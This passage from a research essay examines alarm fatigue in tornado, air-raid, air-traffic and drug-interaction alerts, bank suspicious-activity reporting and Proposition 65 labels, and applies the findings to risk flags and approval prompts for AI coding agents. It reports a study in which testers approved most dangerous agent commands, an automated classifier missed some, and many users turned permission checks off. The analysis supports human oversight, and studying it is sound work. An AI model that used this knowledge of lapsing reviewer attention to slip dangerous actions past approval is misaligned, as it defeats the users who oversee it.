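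Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, reached the opposite conclusion. In the summer of 2016 they ran four online surveys of 4,162 people across the southeastern United States and matched each person's postcode to five years of local warnings. Neither the actual false-alarm ratio in a person's county nor the number of warnings predicted whether they had taken protective action. Residents thought warnings were more accurate than they were, and their guesses were unrelated to the local record. People who believed false alarms were more common were also more likely to take shelter.

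These surveys can't rule out a cry-wolf effect, because Lim and colleagues were mostly comparing people who had heard many false alarms with people who had heard even more. The average county false alarm ratio was about 87%, and for about 30% of participants, every local warning in the five years had been false. Any such effect might already have occurred at a much lower ratio. The surveys also relied on people's memory of what they had done.

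Lim and colleagues report that in an earlier survey of 804 residents, by Trainor and colleagues, the actual local false-alarm ratio predicted whether people took protective action, but not how common they thought false alarms were. If that is right, false alarms can change behaviour without people noticing, and asking users whether they trust the flags wouldn't tell a developer that the flags were losing their effect.

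### Air-raid alerts in Ukraine

Phone data measure behaviour more directly. Van Dijcke, Wright and Polyak (2023), in *Public response to government alerts saves lives during Russian invasion of Ukraine*, tracked the movements of 17 million mobile devices around more than 3,000 air-raid alerts between March and September 2022. They compared movement in the ten minutes before each alert with that in the half hour after it. Early in the war, people moved quickly after an alert, but by July to September their response had shrunk considerably.

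Van Dijcke and colleagues checked whether the decline could be explained by people finding shelter closer by. The phones' altitude readings showed people going underground in the first months but hardly at all later. The researchers also found the same decline among phones at least 100 metres from home, whose owners couldn't have been sheltering in their own hallways.

Van Dijcke and colleagues then tested the cry-wolf explanation by dividing the alerts by how many recent local alerts had been false. People's response faded just as much where false alarms were less common. It faded most where people had spent more time under alert in the previous three weeks. The researchers conclude that people were tired of alerts and hadn't merely learned to distrust them.

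Their test doesn't fully rule out the possibility that people were weighing the risk. An alert can be accurate for a region and still mean a very small risk to any one person in it, and someone who has lived through dozens of attacks may decide that sheltering isn't worth another lost hour. People responded more strongly to alerts when the danger seemed greater. The response rose by about 50% when the government had issued a special nationwide warning, for example around Independence Day, and was also stronger near the front line.

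Van Dijcke and colleagues estimate that the alerts prevented casualties equal to 35 to 45% of the number that occurred, even though people responded less over time. They estimate that a further 8 to 15% of the observed casualties could have been avoided if people had kept responding as they did at first. Both estimates assume that the link between movement and casualties early in the war also held later.

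### Air traffic control

The clearest evidence against a cry-wolf effect comes from air traffic controllers, who receive a conflict alert when two aircraft are on course to pass too close to each other. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, examined radar tracks and controllers' behaviour around 495 such alerts, 45% of which were false. The share ranged from 28% to 58%. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but there was no evidence that they ignored true alerts or reacted to them more slowly. A companion paper, *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009), reports the same result for 497 alerts at five facilities.

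Controllers often changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded. They were watching the traffic themselves, and the alert was a backup. A user who asks an agent to repair a program and then turns to something else isn't watching the agent's work.

The alerts were also far more accurate than most agents' flags are likely to be. Between 28% and 58% of them were false, so their precision was 42% to 72%, compared with 29% and 3% in the running example. *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments* (Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai, 2008) reports a higher share of nuisance alerts, 62% of conflict alerts for aircraft en route, but more than a third of those alerts were still useful. Controllers' ability to cope when half the alerts are false doesn't show that people could cope with 97% false alerts.

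### Why the results differ

Controllers can check an alert against the radar picture, usually within seconds. Wickens and colleagues found that they complied less with alerts about conflicts that were hard to visualise, and so harder to check. Someone in Kyiv can't check whether a missile is coming. Users of a coding agent are in between. They can read the command, but to know whether deleting a folder matters they may have to open it, which takes longer than the half-minute assumed in the example.

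It may also matter whether a false alarm looks reasonable afterwards. Official statistics count a tornado warning as false if the tornado struck somewhere else or at another time, or if nobody could confirm it. Some residents in Trainor and colleagues' survey regarded a storm that changed direction as a near miss. People who heard the wind while they sheltered may not feel that the forecaster misled them, which would help explain why people overestimate the accuracy of warnings. When an agent flags an action unnecessarily, the user sees no similar sign of danger. If the user approves a deletion and nothing bad happens, the interruption seems pointless.

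Another factor is how much time and effort it takes to obey a warning. *The Time Cost of Tornado Warnings and the Savings with Storm-Based Warnings* estimates that people in the United States spent an average of 234 million hours a year under tornado warnings between 1996 and 2004, time worth about $2.7 billion annually. In Ukraine, the response weakened most where alerts had taken up the most time. For a controller, changing a course in response to an alert is ordinary work. But a user who refuses an agent's action holds up the task they asked the agent to do, while approving it takes one keystroke.

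On all three conditions, approval prompts look more like the cases in which people stopped paying attention. This is an inference from comparing very different settings, because none of these researchers deliberately varied the conditions.

### Approval prompts for a coding agent

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) describes a more direct test. Through a research vendor, the company hired 1,053 testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. They worked in a test environment, where the agent asked for permission to run commands. Once per session, the text of a permission prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it.

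The testers refused it 143 times, or 13.6% of the time. Anthropic's automated check, the classifier behind auto mode, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. The published comparisons give the full breakdown:

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The developer Simon Willison pointed out that the check still missed 11% of the commands, or 116. The testers caught only six of those, so a person and the check together would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for the check alone.

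Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed the same. The testers' decline looks like habituation. If so, it happened within one session, whereas Vance and colleagues' students took three weeks. But Anthropic doesn't report how it chose when to show the dangerous command. If faster workers saw more prompts, the testers who reached 50 may have been less careful from the start. Even the early refusal rate is very low, so session length doesn't explain most of the failure.

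Anthropic also reports that its customers approve 97% of permission prompts, compared with 93% in the company's earlier account. That figure alone is weak evidence of inattention. If only 0.2% of actions are dangerous, someone who judged every prompt correctly would approve 99.8% of them. The experiment is much better evidence because the right answer there was always to refuse.

When Claude Code presents a plan for approval, users reject it 39% of the time, so they still read at least some of what the agent shows them. Anthropic takes the contrast with individual commands as a sign that people scrutinise plans more closely. The two rejection rates aren't directly comparable, though, because a user can reject a safe plan for being slow or clumsy, while most individual commands give little reason to object.

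Many users have gone further and removed the prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking, usually a blanket permission such as one to run Python. About 62% had either turned off permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. Like the hospital staff who disabled their monitors, these users also lose the warnings that would have been accurate.

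Anthropic sells the automated check that did better, and it published these results to explain why it was making that check the default. The test setting probably made people look worse than they are at work. The testers had no code of their own to lose, and browser research shows that having less at stake can matter a lot. Akhawe and Felt measured a 33% click-through rate for Firefox's certificate warning in ordinary use, while laboratory studies of slightly older versions had found 55% to 80%. In one of those studies, nearly half the participants said they had clicked through because they felt safe in the laboratory or wanted to finish the task. However, Anthropic's testers knew that someone was evaluating them, which might have made them unusually careful.

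The study's main limitation as evidence about risk flags is that its prompts carried no severity label, so testers had no signal that a dangerous command deserved a closer look than the harmless ones around it. The study therefore measures what happens when software asks about everything, which is the situation flags are meant to prevent. Anthropic also did not vary how often the prompts appeared or how many of them were justified.

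People catch a larger share of threats when threats are common and they know to look for them. Wauters (2026), in *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, analysed more than 40,000 plays of a browser game in which the player approves or refuses an agent's commands under time pressure. About 34% of the commands were threats, and the average player caught two-thirds of them. That catch rate is five times the one in Anthropic's study, although the players knew that the aim of the game was to spot threats.

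Bravo-Lillo and colleagues (2014) did vary frequency, in an experiment with online workers that Vance and colleagues summarise. They showed people the same dialog box at one of four frequencies and then changed its message. The most frequent exposure cut the share of people who noticed the change immediately to about a third. Both findings suggest that a prompt on 56 actions out of 10,000 would be read more carefully than a prompt on every one. The size of that improvement matters a lot. If users stopped dangerous actions as rarely as Anthropic's testers did, they would stop about two of the 16 that the agent flags. If they did as well as the students in their first days with the app store, they would stop 14.

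## Whether minor warnings weaken serious ones, and whether severity levels help

Severity levels are meant to let an agent report small risks without using up the attention needed for large ones. They fail at this if minor warnings weaken serious ones, which can happen in two ways. Within a single message, trivial risks can make the whole list seem less alarming, which psychologists call argument dilution. Between messages, people used to dismissing one kind of signal may also dismiss a more serious one that resembles it. Unlike habituation to one repeated signal, this spillover can affect a warning the person has never seen before.

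### Lists that mix grave and trivial risks

The US Food and Drug Administration requires drug advertisements to list frequent side effects along with severe ones, so a commercial may mention thoughts of suicide and dry mouth in the same sentence. *The Unintended Consequences of Argument Dilution in Direct-to-Consumer Drug Advertisements* (Sivanathan and Kakkar, 2017) reports six experiments, with 3,059 Americans, on how such lists affect people's judgement.

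In one experiment, 804 people listened to a real commercial for the antidepressant Cymbalta. Half heard all 78 seconds. The others heard a version three seconds shorter, from which the researchers had cut nausea, dry mouth and constipation. Everyone then rated the severity of the drug's side effects on a scale from 1 to 7. People who heard about the three extra side effects gave lower ratings. The same thing happened with other drugs and formats:

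| Drug and format | People | Severity, full list | Severity, major side effects only | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cymbalta, audio commercial | 804 | 5.43 | 5.62 | 0.17 |
| Lunesta, print advertisement | 400 | 4.09 | 4.41 | 0.25 |
| Abilify, one-page fact box | 399 | 5.33 | 5.74 | 0.37 |
| Concerta, advertisement text | 452 | 5.13 | 5.47 | 0.30 |
| Invented sleeping drug, short description | 400 | 5.52 | 5.85 | 0.33 |

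The pooled difference is small, at 0.285 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.20 to 0.37). If ratings follow a bell curve, there is about a 58% chance that a random person who saw only the major side effects would give a higher rating than a random person who saw the full list. The chance would be 50% if the lists made no difference.

Sivanathan and Kakkar think that people average the items on a list. Someone who scores suicidal thoughts at 10 and dry mouth at 2 would score a drug that causes both at 6, although it is no safer than one that causes only suicidal thoughts. Inattention is a less likely explanation, because people who heard the full Cymbalta commercial remembered more of the major side effects than people who heard a shorter version (an average of 3.18 compared with 2.78). People who remembered more major side effects also rated the drug as more dangerous, but only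 if they had heard the shorter version.

If averaging is the cause, making the major side effects stand out should help, and it did. The researchers showed a third group the full list for the invented sleeping drug, with memory loss, depression, liver problems and suicidal thoughts in larger, bold red type, and headache and dry mouth in ordinary black. The severity rating returned to 5.84, almost exactly the rating for the major side effects alone.

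Nobody in these experiments had to decide whether to take a drug. The longer lists did not directly make the drugs more attractive, although Sivanathan and Kakkar infer an indirect effect through the lower severity ratings. The wording of the question may also partly explain those ratings. "How serious are the side effects?" could mean how serious they typically are, in which case a lower answer after hearing about dry mouth is reasonable.

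*Evidence on the Effects of Mandatory Disclaimers in Advertising* (Green and Armstrong, 2012) reviews four experiments, with 555 people, in which weak negative information strengthened people's favourable view of a product. Green and Armstrong oppose mandatory disclaimers but also cite a meta-analysis in which warnings raised compliance by an average of 15.7%. In a third of its 79 comparisons, the warning made no difference or reduced safe behaviour.

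### Crowded labels

Harmless text can also crowd a warning. In *Consumer Processing of Hazard Warning Information* (Magat, Viscusi and Huber, 1988), interviewers stopped 957 shoppers in Greensboro, North Carolina, and gave each two minutes to examine a bottle of toilet cleaner or insect spray. They then took the bottle away and asked what directions the shopper would give a friend who had never used the product.

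Two of the five labels were for the cleaner and three were for the insect spray. For both products, adding warnings to a label that had none increased the number of risks and precautions people recalled by more than half. But people who saw the warnings on the spray recalled fewer of the instructions for using it. An effective warning can therefore reduce how much people remember of the other information on a label.

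Two of the spray labels had the same warnings, but one of them, modelled on a real product, also had many more instructions for use. The extra text made no detectable difference to the total number of risks and precautions people recalled (t = −0.19), but they recalled more of the risks, fewer of the precautions and fewer of the instructions. Each of these changes was about a fifth of a standard deviation, with t-values of about 1.9. Magat and colleagues call them significant, but they fall just short of the usual two-sided 5% threshold.

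This evidence against long warnings is weaker than it may seem, because the added text described how to use the product, not minor risks. But it does suggest that a crowded message can leave people more aware of danger and less sure what to do about it.

### Spillover from routine notifications

Software shows people many dialog boxes unrelated to danger, and they learn to click these away. *The Fog of Warnings* (Vance, Eargle and colleagues, 2019) tested whether this habit carries over to security warnings. The researchers recruited 600 people online to sort web images of Batman into photographs and cartoons. After each image, a notification showed participants their score, and they had to click "continue". Each participant also saw one other message, either after the first image and before any notifications, or after 14 notifications.

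For most participants that message was one of four simulated messages from the Firefox browser. A request for the user's location looked most like the score notification, and a request to install an add-on looked fairly similar. Messages about saving a program and opening a spreadsheet with macros (small programs inside the file) looked quite different. About 60 people saw each message at each point. The percentages below follow from the odds in the paper:

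| Message | Clicked through, no earlier notifications | Clicked through, after 14 | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location request (most similar) | about 25% | about 46% | 2.60 (1.20–5.62) |
| Add-on request (similar) | about 25% | about 39% | 1.95 (0.89–4.24) |
| Save a program (different) | about 3% | about 3% | 1.00 (0.14–7.34) |
| Open macros (different) | about 13% | about 8% | 0.59 (0.18–1.92) |

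Fourteen harmless notifications within a few minutes nearly doubled the share of people who accepted the location request. To check for general fatigue, the researchers showed another group a picture of a yellow duck instead of a warning. People responded to the duck about as quickly after 14 notifications as after none, so fatigue probably doesn't explain the result.

The evidence that a different appearance protects a warning is weaker. The confidence interval for the add-on request is consistent with no effect, and the result was significant only on a one-tailed test. So few people clicked through the program warning at either point that the experiment could have missed a large increase. The messages also differed in what they asked for as well as how they looked. *The Fog of Warnings* (2025), a later paper with nearly the same title, adds two field experiments and a brain-imaging study.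 It reports that designers can reduce spillover by making warnings look different from notifications or require a different response.

### Drug alerts with and without levels

Hospitals have tried severity levels on a large scale. Their prescribing software warns doctors when two drugs interact, and some systems treat dangerous combinations differently from minor ones.

*Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009) compared two academic hospitals that used the same service to detect drug interactions. One displayed alerts differently according to severity, and the other did not. Over a year, the hospitals produced 71,350 alerts. Doctors complied with 29% of them at the hospital that distinguished alerts by severity and 10% at the other.

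Doctors complied with 100% of the most severe alerts at the hospital that used severity levels and 34% at the hospital that didn't. But the software at the first hospital blocked doctors from ordering those drug combinations, so the 100% doesn't show that they paid more attention. The moderately severe alerts are better evidence. Doctors accepted 29% of them with levels and 10% without. *Tiered Inpatient DDI Acceptance Rates*, a presentation slide on these results, suggests that the hospital with levels interrupted its doctors less often and so tired them less. If so, the levels helped mainly by removing interruptions. The two hospitals may also have differed in other ways.

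Doctors at the hospital without levels were already more than three times as likely to accept a severe alert as a moderate one. They could apparently recognise many of the serious interactions from the drugs themselves.

A Boston hospital later moved in the opposite direction. Wright, Aaron and colleagues (2018), in *Reduced Effectiveness of Interruptive Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts*, studied its outpatient clinics before and after the hospital switched from its own software to a commercial system in 2015. The old software blocked the most dangerous drug combinations, required a reason for overriding a middle-level alert, and showed the lowest-level alerts as text that didn't interrupt the doctor. In the new system as the hospital configured it, alerts at all three levels interrupted the doctor and could be overridden. Only a colour, an icon and a label distinguished the levels.

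| Arrangement | Top level accepted | Middle level accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Old software: each level has a different consequence | 100% (forced) | 29.3% |
| New software: levels differ in colour, icon and label | 8.4% | 7.5% |
| New software, six months before the lowest level was hidden | 9.1% | 6.9% |
| New software, six months after | 12.7% | 9.2% |

When the severity levels differed only visually, doctors accepted the most serious alerts barely more often than the mid-level ones. Acceptance fell partly because a larger database covered more trivial interactions and raised interrupting alerts from about 2 to 11 per 100 orders. But acceptance also fell for the same pairs of drugs. For example, doctors accepted 31.7% of alerts about combining the antibiotic ciprofloxacin with the blood thinner warfarin under the old software and 17.9% under the new.

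Wright and colleagues think the loss of strong differences between severity levels was probably the main cause. But the new software also showed alerts at the end of the ordering process instead of when the doctor chose a drug, and it let doctors dismiss a whole batch with one click. Either change could have made dismissals more common.

### Removing the minor alerts

In March 2016 the Boston hospital hid the lowest-level alerts unless a doctor asked to see them, which halved the number of interrupting interaction alerts. Acceptance of the most serious alerts rose from 9.1% to 12.7%, a relative gain of 40%, but doctors still overrode about seven in eight of them (see table). This comparison is cleaner than the one between the two software systems because the remaining alerts looked the same before and after.

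*The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (2019) describes a similar change at a Baltimore hospital. Among orders that triggered only one alert, doctors accepted 2.1% of interaction alerts (398 of 19,217) before the hospital switched off the intermediate level and 3.9% of 4,461 afterwards. The two rates are not directly comparable, because the first covers both intermediate and severe alerts and the second covers only severe ones. If about 4,461 of the earlier alerts were severe and doctors already accepted 3.9% of those, or about 174, they would have accepted the other 224 from 14,756 intermediate alerts, a rate of 1.5%. Removing the intermediate alerts would then have raised the overall rate to 3.9% even if no doctor became more attentive.

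The Baltimore hospital's software showed interaction alerts in the same font and colour as alerts about allergies and duplicate prescriptions. Doctors did not accept the other two kinds more often after most of the interaction alerts were removed, which suggests that the interaction alerts had not been leading doctors to ignore them. Acceptance of duplicate-prescription alerts stayed at 7.7%, and acceptance of allergy alerts fell from 21.4% to 17.9%.

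These results are evidence against a large, quickly reversible spillover, but they don't rule out a lasting one. Wright and colleagues raise the possibility that users who have stopped trusting a system won't start again when it improves. This gives developers a reason to get the severity levels right before release.

A top severity level isn't enough if trivial cases fill it. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* examines 38,409 alerts that a teaching hospital's software rated "very severe" between 2019 and 2021. Doctors overrode 88.2% of them. Pharmacists who reviewed overrides recommended a change in only 3.2% of cases, which suggests that most of the overrides were reasonable. One combination of two kinds of blood thinner accounted for almost half of the alerts.

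Part of the trouble is that companies that supply drug databases must rate each combination without knowing the patient, as *Criteria for assessing high-priority drug-drug interactions for clinical decision support* points out. The paper recommends severity levels but finds no consensus on how many there should be. One expert consulted for it argued that an interaction should count as more severe when the doctor has an easy alternative. An agent could likewise rate permanently deleting a folder as more severe when it could move the folder to the bin instead.

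### Graded alarms and the terror alert

In 1988 Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz tested alarms with several levels, called likelihood alarm displays, which used colours or spoken phrases to show how probable a problem was. Operators performed a tracking task while checking a set of numbers for signs of trouble. The graded alarms could help them divide their attention between the two tasks without necessarily adding to their mental load. But Wickens and Colcombe found no benefit from three alert levels over two in their study of student pilots.

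Such alarms indicate how likely a problem is, while an agent's flag usually indicates how severe it would be. A risk can be high on one measure and low on the other. An action with a 1% chance of destroying a database and one that will certainly waste ten minutes might both deserve a MEDIUM, but the reader should check different things in each case.

The US colour-coded terror alert, introduced in 2002, lacked reliable base rates and had no distinct instructions for each level. It had five levels, but the national level never dropped below the middle one. A change from yellow to orange gave police and airports some work, but most citizens had little to do except be vigilant. The government withdrew the scale in 2011. It is a poor test of severity levels in general, since few people could check whether a warning had been right, but it illustrates that levels mean little when the lower ones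 go unused and people do the same thing at each.

### A three-level flag in which only HIGH interrupts

These cases suggest three conditions for useful severity levels: the top level stays rare, looks different from every level below it, and requires a different response. The hospital studies give most support to the third condition, since colours and labels achieved little when every level interrupted the doctor in the same way. No study here varied all three conditions separately.

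The OpenHands default meets the last condition, because HIGH stops the agent and MEDIUM doesn't. If users never see the MEDIUM labels, those labels can't make them take HIGH labels less seriously. But any dangerous action the agent labels MEDIUM then runs without users seeing it, including the two among the 400 doubtful ones.

A developer could lower the threshold so that MEDIUM interrupts too, and rely on the labels to preserve attention for HIGH. Suppose users stop half of the dangerous MEDIUM actions. They prevent one more dangerous action on average, which saves 960 half-minutes of repairs, and spend 400 half-minutes reading the extra prompts. The net gain is 560. But if the MEDIUM prompts also make users less likely to stop each of the 16 dangerous HIGH actions, the gain disappears once that chance falls by more than:

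560 ÷ (16 × 960) = 0.036, or about 3.6 percentage points

In the Batman experiment, seeing 14 notifications cut the share of people who refused the warning most similar to them by about 21 percentage points. Those people were sorting pictures for a small payment, so the size of the drop doesn't carry over to engineers. But software developers also click through many routine boxes, so they would probably refuse fewer warnings too. A MEDIUM prompt that differs from a HIGH prompt by only one word and a colour would therefore probably weaken the HIGH one.

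The same reasoning applies to prompts without a severity level. If an agent often asks whether to continue, in the same box and with the same key for "yes", those questions could weaken HIGH warnings as much as MEDIUM ones would. An agent that often omits the rating, so that its actions count as UNKNOWN, would also show the user many prompts that look much like HIGH ones.

Keeping HIGH rare is harder under a table that rates every file deletion HIGH. The teaching hospital's blood-thinner alerts suggest counting which commands produce the most HIGH labels. If deleting temporary files accounts for half of them, the developer can halve the number of HIGH prompts by lowering the rating for that one case, without changing any other ratings.

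Argument dilution matters when one prompt covers several actions. In the OpenHands sample program, one prompt might cover a command that erases a database and three harmless edits. If people average the risks, the batch will seem safer than the erasure alone. The developer could put the HIGH action in its own prompt, or at least print it in bold red. The drug experiments support the red type for ratings of severity, but we can only guess whether it would make a busy engineer refuse the command.

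How much effort a HIGH prompt should require is also a guess. Making users type a folder's name before deleting it would break the habit of pressing one key, but people can get used to typing too. The blocked drug combinations suggest reserving outright refusal for actions that are almost never justified, because refusal works even when no one is paying attention but also stops the rare user who has a good reason.

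## How liability leads people to overstate or understate their own risks

Someone who judges a risk correctly may still overstate or understate it, because the report affects who gets the blame. When people are punished mainly for staying silent, they report defensively, giving warnings to protect themselves from blame. Banks, manufacturers and government officials are often in this position. Software companies that grade the flaws in their own products have reasons to understate how serious those flaws are.

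### Takáts's "crying wolf" model

US banks must file a suspicious activity report with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the US Treasury, when they suspect money laundering. These reports help investigators choose their targets. A bank may face a large fine if it fails to report a transfer later shown to be laundering, but it loses only the time spent on paperwork if it reports an innocent customer.

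Takáts (2011), in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"*, showed how this imbalance can make the reports useless. In the 2006 working version, Takáts models a single transfer in four steps:

1. The bank decides whether to monitor the transfer, at a cost m. If it does, it sees a signal of laundering that is either high or low. The signal is right more than half the time but never certain, so any transfer could be laundering.
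2. The bank decides whether to file a report, at a cost c. The report can't convey everything the bank knows, so the government learns only that the bank filed one.
3. The government decides how hard to investigate. It puts more effort into reported transfers but also looks into some that the bank didn't report.
4. If the government proves laundering in a transfer the bank didn't report, it fines the bank an amount F.

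A bank that has seen the signal therefore reports the transfer when:

chance of laundering × chance of discovery without a report × F > c

If F is high enough, this holds even when the signal is low.

As an invented example, suppose 100 of 10,000 transfers are laundering and the signal is right 90% of the time. It is high for 90 laundering transfers and 990 innocent ones, and low for the other 10 laundering transfers and 8,910 innocent ones. The chance of laundering is 8.3% after a high signal and 0.11% after a low one. Suppose also that monitoring costs $20 per transfer, a report costs $100, and the government uncovers the truth about 1% of unreported transfers. In the model, the government's best level of effort is proportional to the chance of laundering, so if the bank reports only high signals, the government uncovers the truth about 74% of reported transfers.

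Monitoring is worthwhile for the bank only if the fine is at least about $342,000. If the fine is above about $8.9 million, the bank also reports every transfer with a low signal.

| Fine | What the bank does | Reports | Transfers the government resolves | Laundering proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Doesn't monitor | 0 | 892 | 9 |
| $1 million | Reports high signals | 1,080 | 892 | 67 |
| $10 million | Reports everything | 10,000 | 892 | 9 |

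The government resolves the same number of transfers either way. With selective reports, it proves 67 of the 100 cases of laundering. When the bank reports everything, the government can't tell from the reports which transfers the bank found suspicious, and it proves nine cases, no more than it would with no reports. The bank has also paid for the monitoring and paperwork.

Letting banks grade the severity of each transfer they report wouldn't necessarily help. If the government fined banks for grading a transfer too low, then by the same reasoning they would give every transfer the top grade.

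### Lower fines and a fee per report

Takáts's first remedy is to lower the fines, and he also suggests a period in which banks with good reporting records are exempt. Becker's economic argument for heavy penalties concerns criminals, whom the state wants to deter, but the banks in Takáts's model are honest informants, and heavy penalties distort what they tell the government.

The model implies that fines should fall as laundering becomes more harmful, because the government then investigates harder on its own and is more likely to catch a bank that doesn't report. If the harm in the example rose by a fifth, the highest fine that keeps reports selective would drop from $8.9 million to $7.4 million. Takáts concludes that the higher fines under the Patriot Act, passed after the September 2001 attacks, were an intuitive mistake.

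The second remedy is to charge banks a fee for each report. If a report costs too little, less than about $2.50 in the example, any fine large enough to make the bank monitor will also make it report everything, so lowering the fine can't solve the problem. A fee raises c until some level of fine works again. It also makes the bank pay for the attention that each report takes from the others, which is the loss k × d × L in the flagging rule. The government could return the money to the banks as a group, since the fee is meant to discourage weak reports, not to raise revenue. The result matters for software because an agent can write a label with almost no effort.

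The model leaves out the profit a bank makes on the transfer, and that profit gives the bank a reason to stay silent. The model also assumes that the government can commit in advance to a level of investigation.

### Evidence from the United States and Europe

Takáts's evidence comes from US trends. By one count, fines and restitution rose sixfold between 1996 and 2001. FinCEN's fines for failing to file reports grew from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004. The annual number of reports from banks and similar institutions grew by an average of 20,381 a year between 1997 and 2000 and by 44,531 a year between 2001 and 2004. But prosecutions in which money laundering was the most serious offence peaked in 1999 and then declined, although estimates of the amount laundered stayed at about 8% of the US economy. In 2005 FinCEN complained of "defensive filing" by banks.

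These trends fit the model, but they could have other causes. Investigators' priorities changed after September 2001, and this count would exclude any conviction for a more serious crime that resulted from a report of suspected laundering.

*The impact of anti-money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) studied 736 Italian banks in 2012 and 2013. Supervisors inspected 325 of them. After an inspection, banks filed 18% more suspicious transaction reports than similar uninspected banks. Inspections that led to disciplinary action drove the increase. The increase included reports that the Italian authority rated as high-risk, so Gara and colleagues conclude that oversight produced more information without lowering its quality.

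The raw averages are a little less reassuring. Inspected banks filed 22 reports per quarter before the inspection and 40 afterwards. The number that the authority rated as high-risk rose from 12 to 19, but the high-risk share fell from about 55% to 47%. These averages are not adjusted for differences between banks or periods.

Italian banks also grade their own reports for risk, on a scale from 1 to 5, which makes them an unusually close parallel to an agent that rates its own actions. The banks graded 65% of the reports 3 or higher, while the authority graded only 50% that high. Gara and colleagues think this may mean that banks overrate their reports. But the authority's rating is also a judgement, and doesn't establish that a crime took place.

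Dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues (2022), in *Are Bankers "Crying Wolf"?*, reach a gloomier conclusion about Italy. They examined the years 2009 to 2012, after the country had replaced standard reporting criteria with a system that relies on banks' own judgement of risk. The change was supposed to reduce needless reports, but they probably increased. Missed laundering probably decreased, though the researchers infer this from their theoretical model, since nobody can directly count the laundering that banks missed.

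The two Italian studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because a lower threshold for reporting would produce both results. In Takáts's model, too, stronger incentives help up to a point and then do harm, and Italian banks may not have reached that point.

Unger and van Waarden (2009), in *Attempts to Dodge Drowning in Data*, found that banks reported more in most countries that adopted a risk-based system, and that the quality of the information fell. In the Netherlands, however, banks filed fewer and better reports. Unger and van Waarden attribute this to legal institutions and culture. According to Gara and colleagues' summary of the study, Dutch supervisors relied on educating banks, while American ones preferred harsh sanctions.

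### US bank reports today

The number of suspicious activity reports filed in the US is still growing, from 4.3 million in fiscal 2022 to 4.6 million in 2023, 4.7 million in 2024 and 4.8 million in 2025, or about 13,000 a day, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). FinCEN imposed more than $1.3 billion in civil penalties in three cases in 2025.

Investigators do use the reports. About 12% of the investigations that the US tax authority's criminal division opened in 2025 began with a filing under the reporting law, usually a suspicious activity report, and 89% had at least one such filing linked to the main suspect. In a FinCEN survey of about 1,400 users, 90% said the data helped them identify new leads, although FinCEN warns that the low response rate may limit the survey's usefulness.

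Given these figures, Takáts's model seems to fit a modern database imperfectly. Agencies searched FinCEN's data more than 63 million times in 2025. An investigator who already has a suspect's name can find a relevant report among millions of useless ones, so dilution matters less than it would if someone had to read each report on arrival. Dilution matters more for an agent's risk flags, because a user must decide about each one before the action runs.

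Banks also struggle to learn which of their reports are useful. *Bank Secrecy Act* (2022), by the US Congress's audit office, GAO, notes that law enforcement agencies usually don't track which reports help them, so FinCEN can't tell the banks.

The Treasury now accepts much of the complaint about defensive filing. In *Remarks by Under Secretary for Terrorism and Financial Intelligence John K. Hurley*, Hurley (2025) told compliance officers that regulatory pressure had produced a growing number of less useful reports. He wants examiners to judge banks by how well they report what law enforcement needs and how rarely they miss what they should have caught.

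In October 2025, FinCEN (2025) and the banking regulators issued guidance intended to reduce unnecessary work. A cash transaction near the $10,000 threshold for automatic reporting isn't enough on its own to require a suspicious activity report, and banks don't have to document a decision not to file one. Hurley had described banks' sense that examiners expected more and more of this documentation. In Takáts's terms, that expectation lowers the net cost of reporting. If documenting a decision not to file takes longer than filing, a bank has a reason to file even when it doesn't suspect anything.

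A rule that FinCEN (2026) proposed in April would come closer to Takáts's first remedy. If a bank had properly set up its anti-money-laundering programme, regulators could take certain actions against the bank only for the most serious deficiencies in carrying out the programme. The change may be smaller than it sounds, because FinCEN's director described a similar enforcement policy in 2014, as Subject to Inquiry's *Old Wine New Bottles* (2026) points out. The rule was still a proposal in late October, when Haque's *Banks want AML data upgrade to complement US regulatory reform* (2026) reported a debate over whether it would make supervision smarter or weaker. Neither the guidance nor the proposal includes Takáts's second remedy, a charge for each report.

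### Proposition 65

California voters passed Proposition 65 in 1986. It requires businesses with at least ten employees to warn people before knowingly exposing them to any of about 900 chemicals that the state lists as causing cancer or reproductive harm. A business is exempt if it can prove that the exposure is low enough, which for a carcinogen means no more than one extra case of cancer per 100,000 people exposed over a lifetime.

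Private citizens and groups can enforce the law by suing after 60 days' notice if no public prosecutor has taken up the case. A court can impose penalties of up to $2,500 per day for each violation. The private enforcer keeps a quarter of the penalty and can recover legal fees. Since the law doesn't punish a business for warning unnecessarily, printing a label may be cheaper than testing the product and much cheaper than defending a lawsuit.

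Private enforcers had issued more than 2,600 notices of violation by July 2026, according to *Proposition 65 in 2026* (2026), a review by the law firm Greenberg Traurig. Counts in *CA Proposition 65* (2026), by the testing company Bureau Veritas, imply about 540 settlements and judgments in the last quarter of 2025. Of these, 302 concerned lead, and nearly half involved food or dietary supplements.

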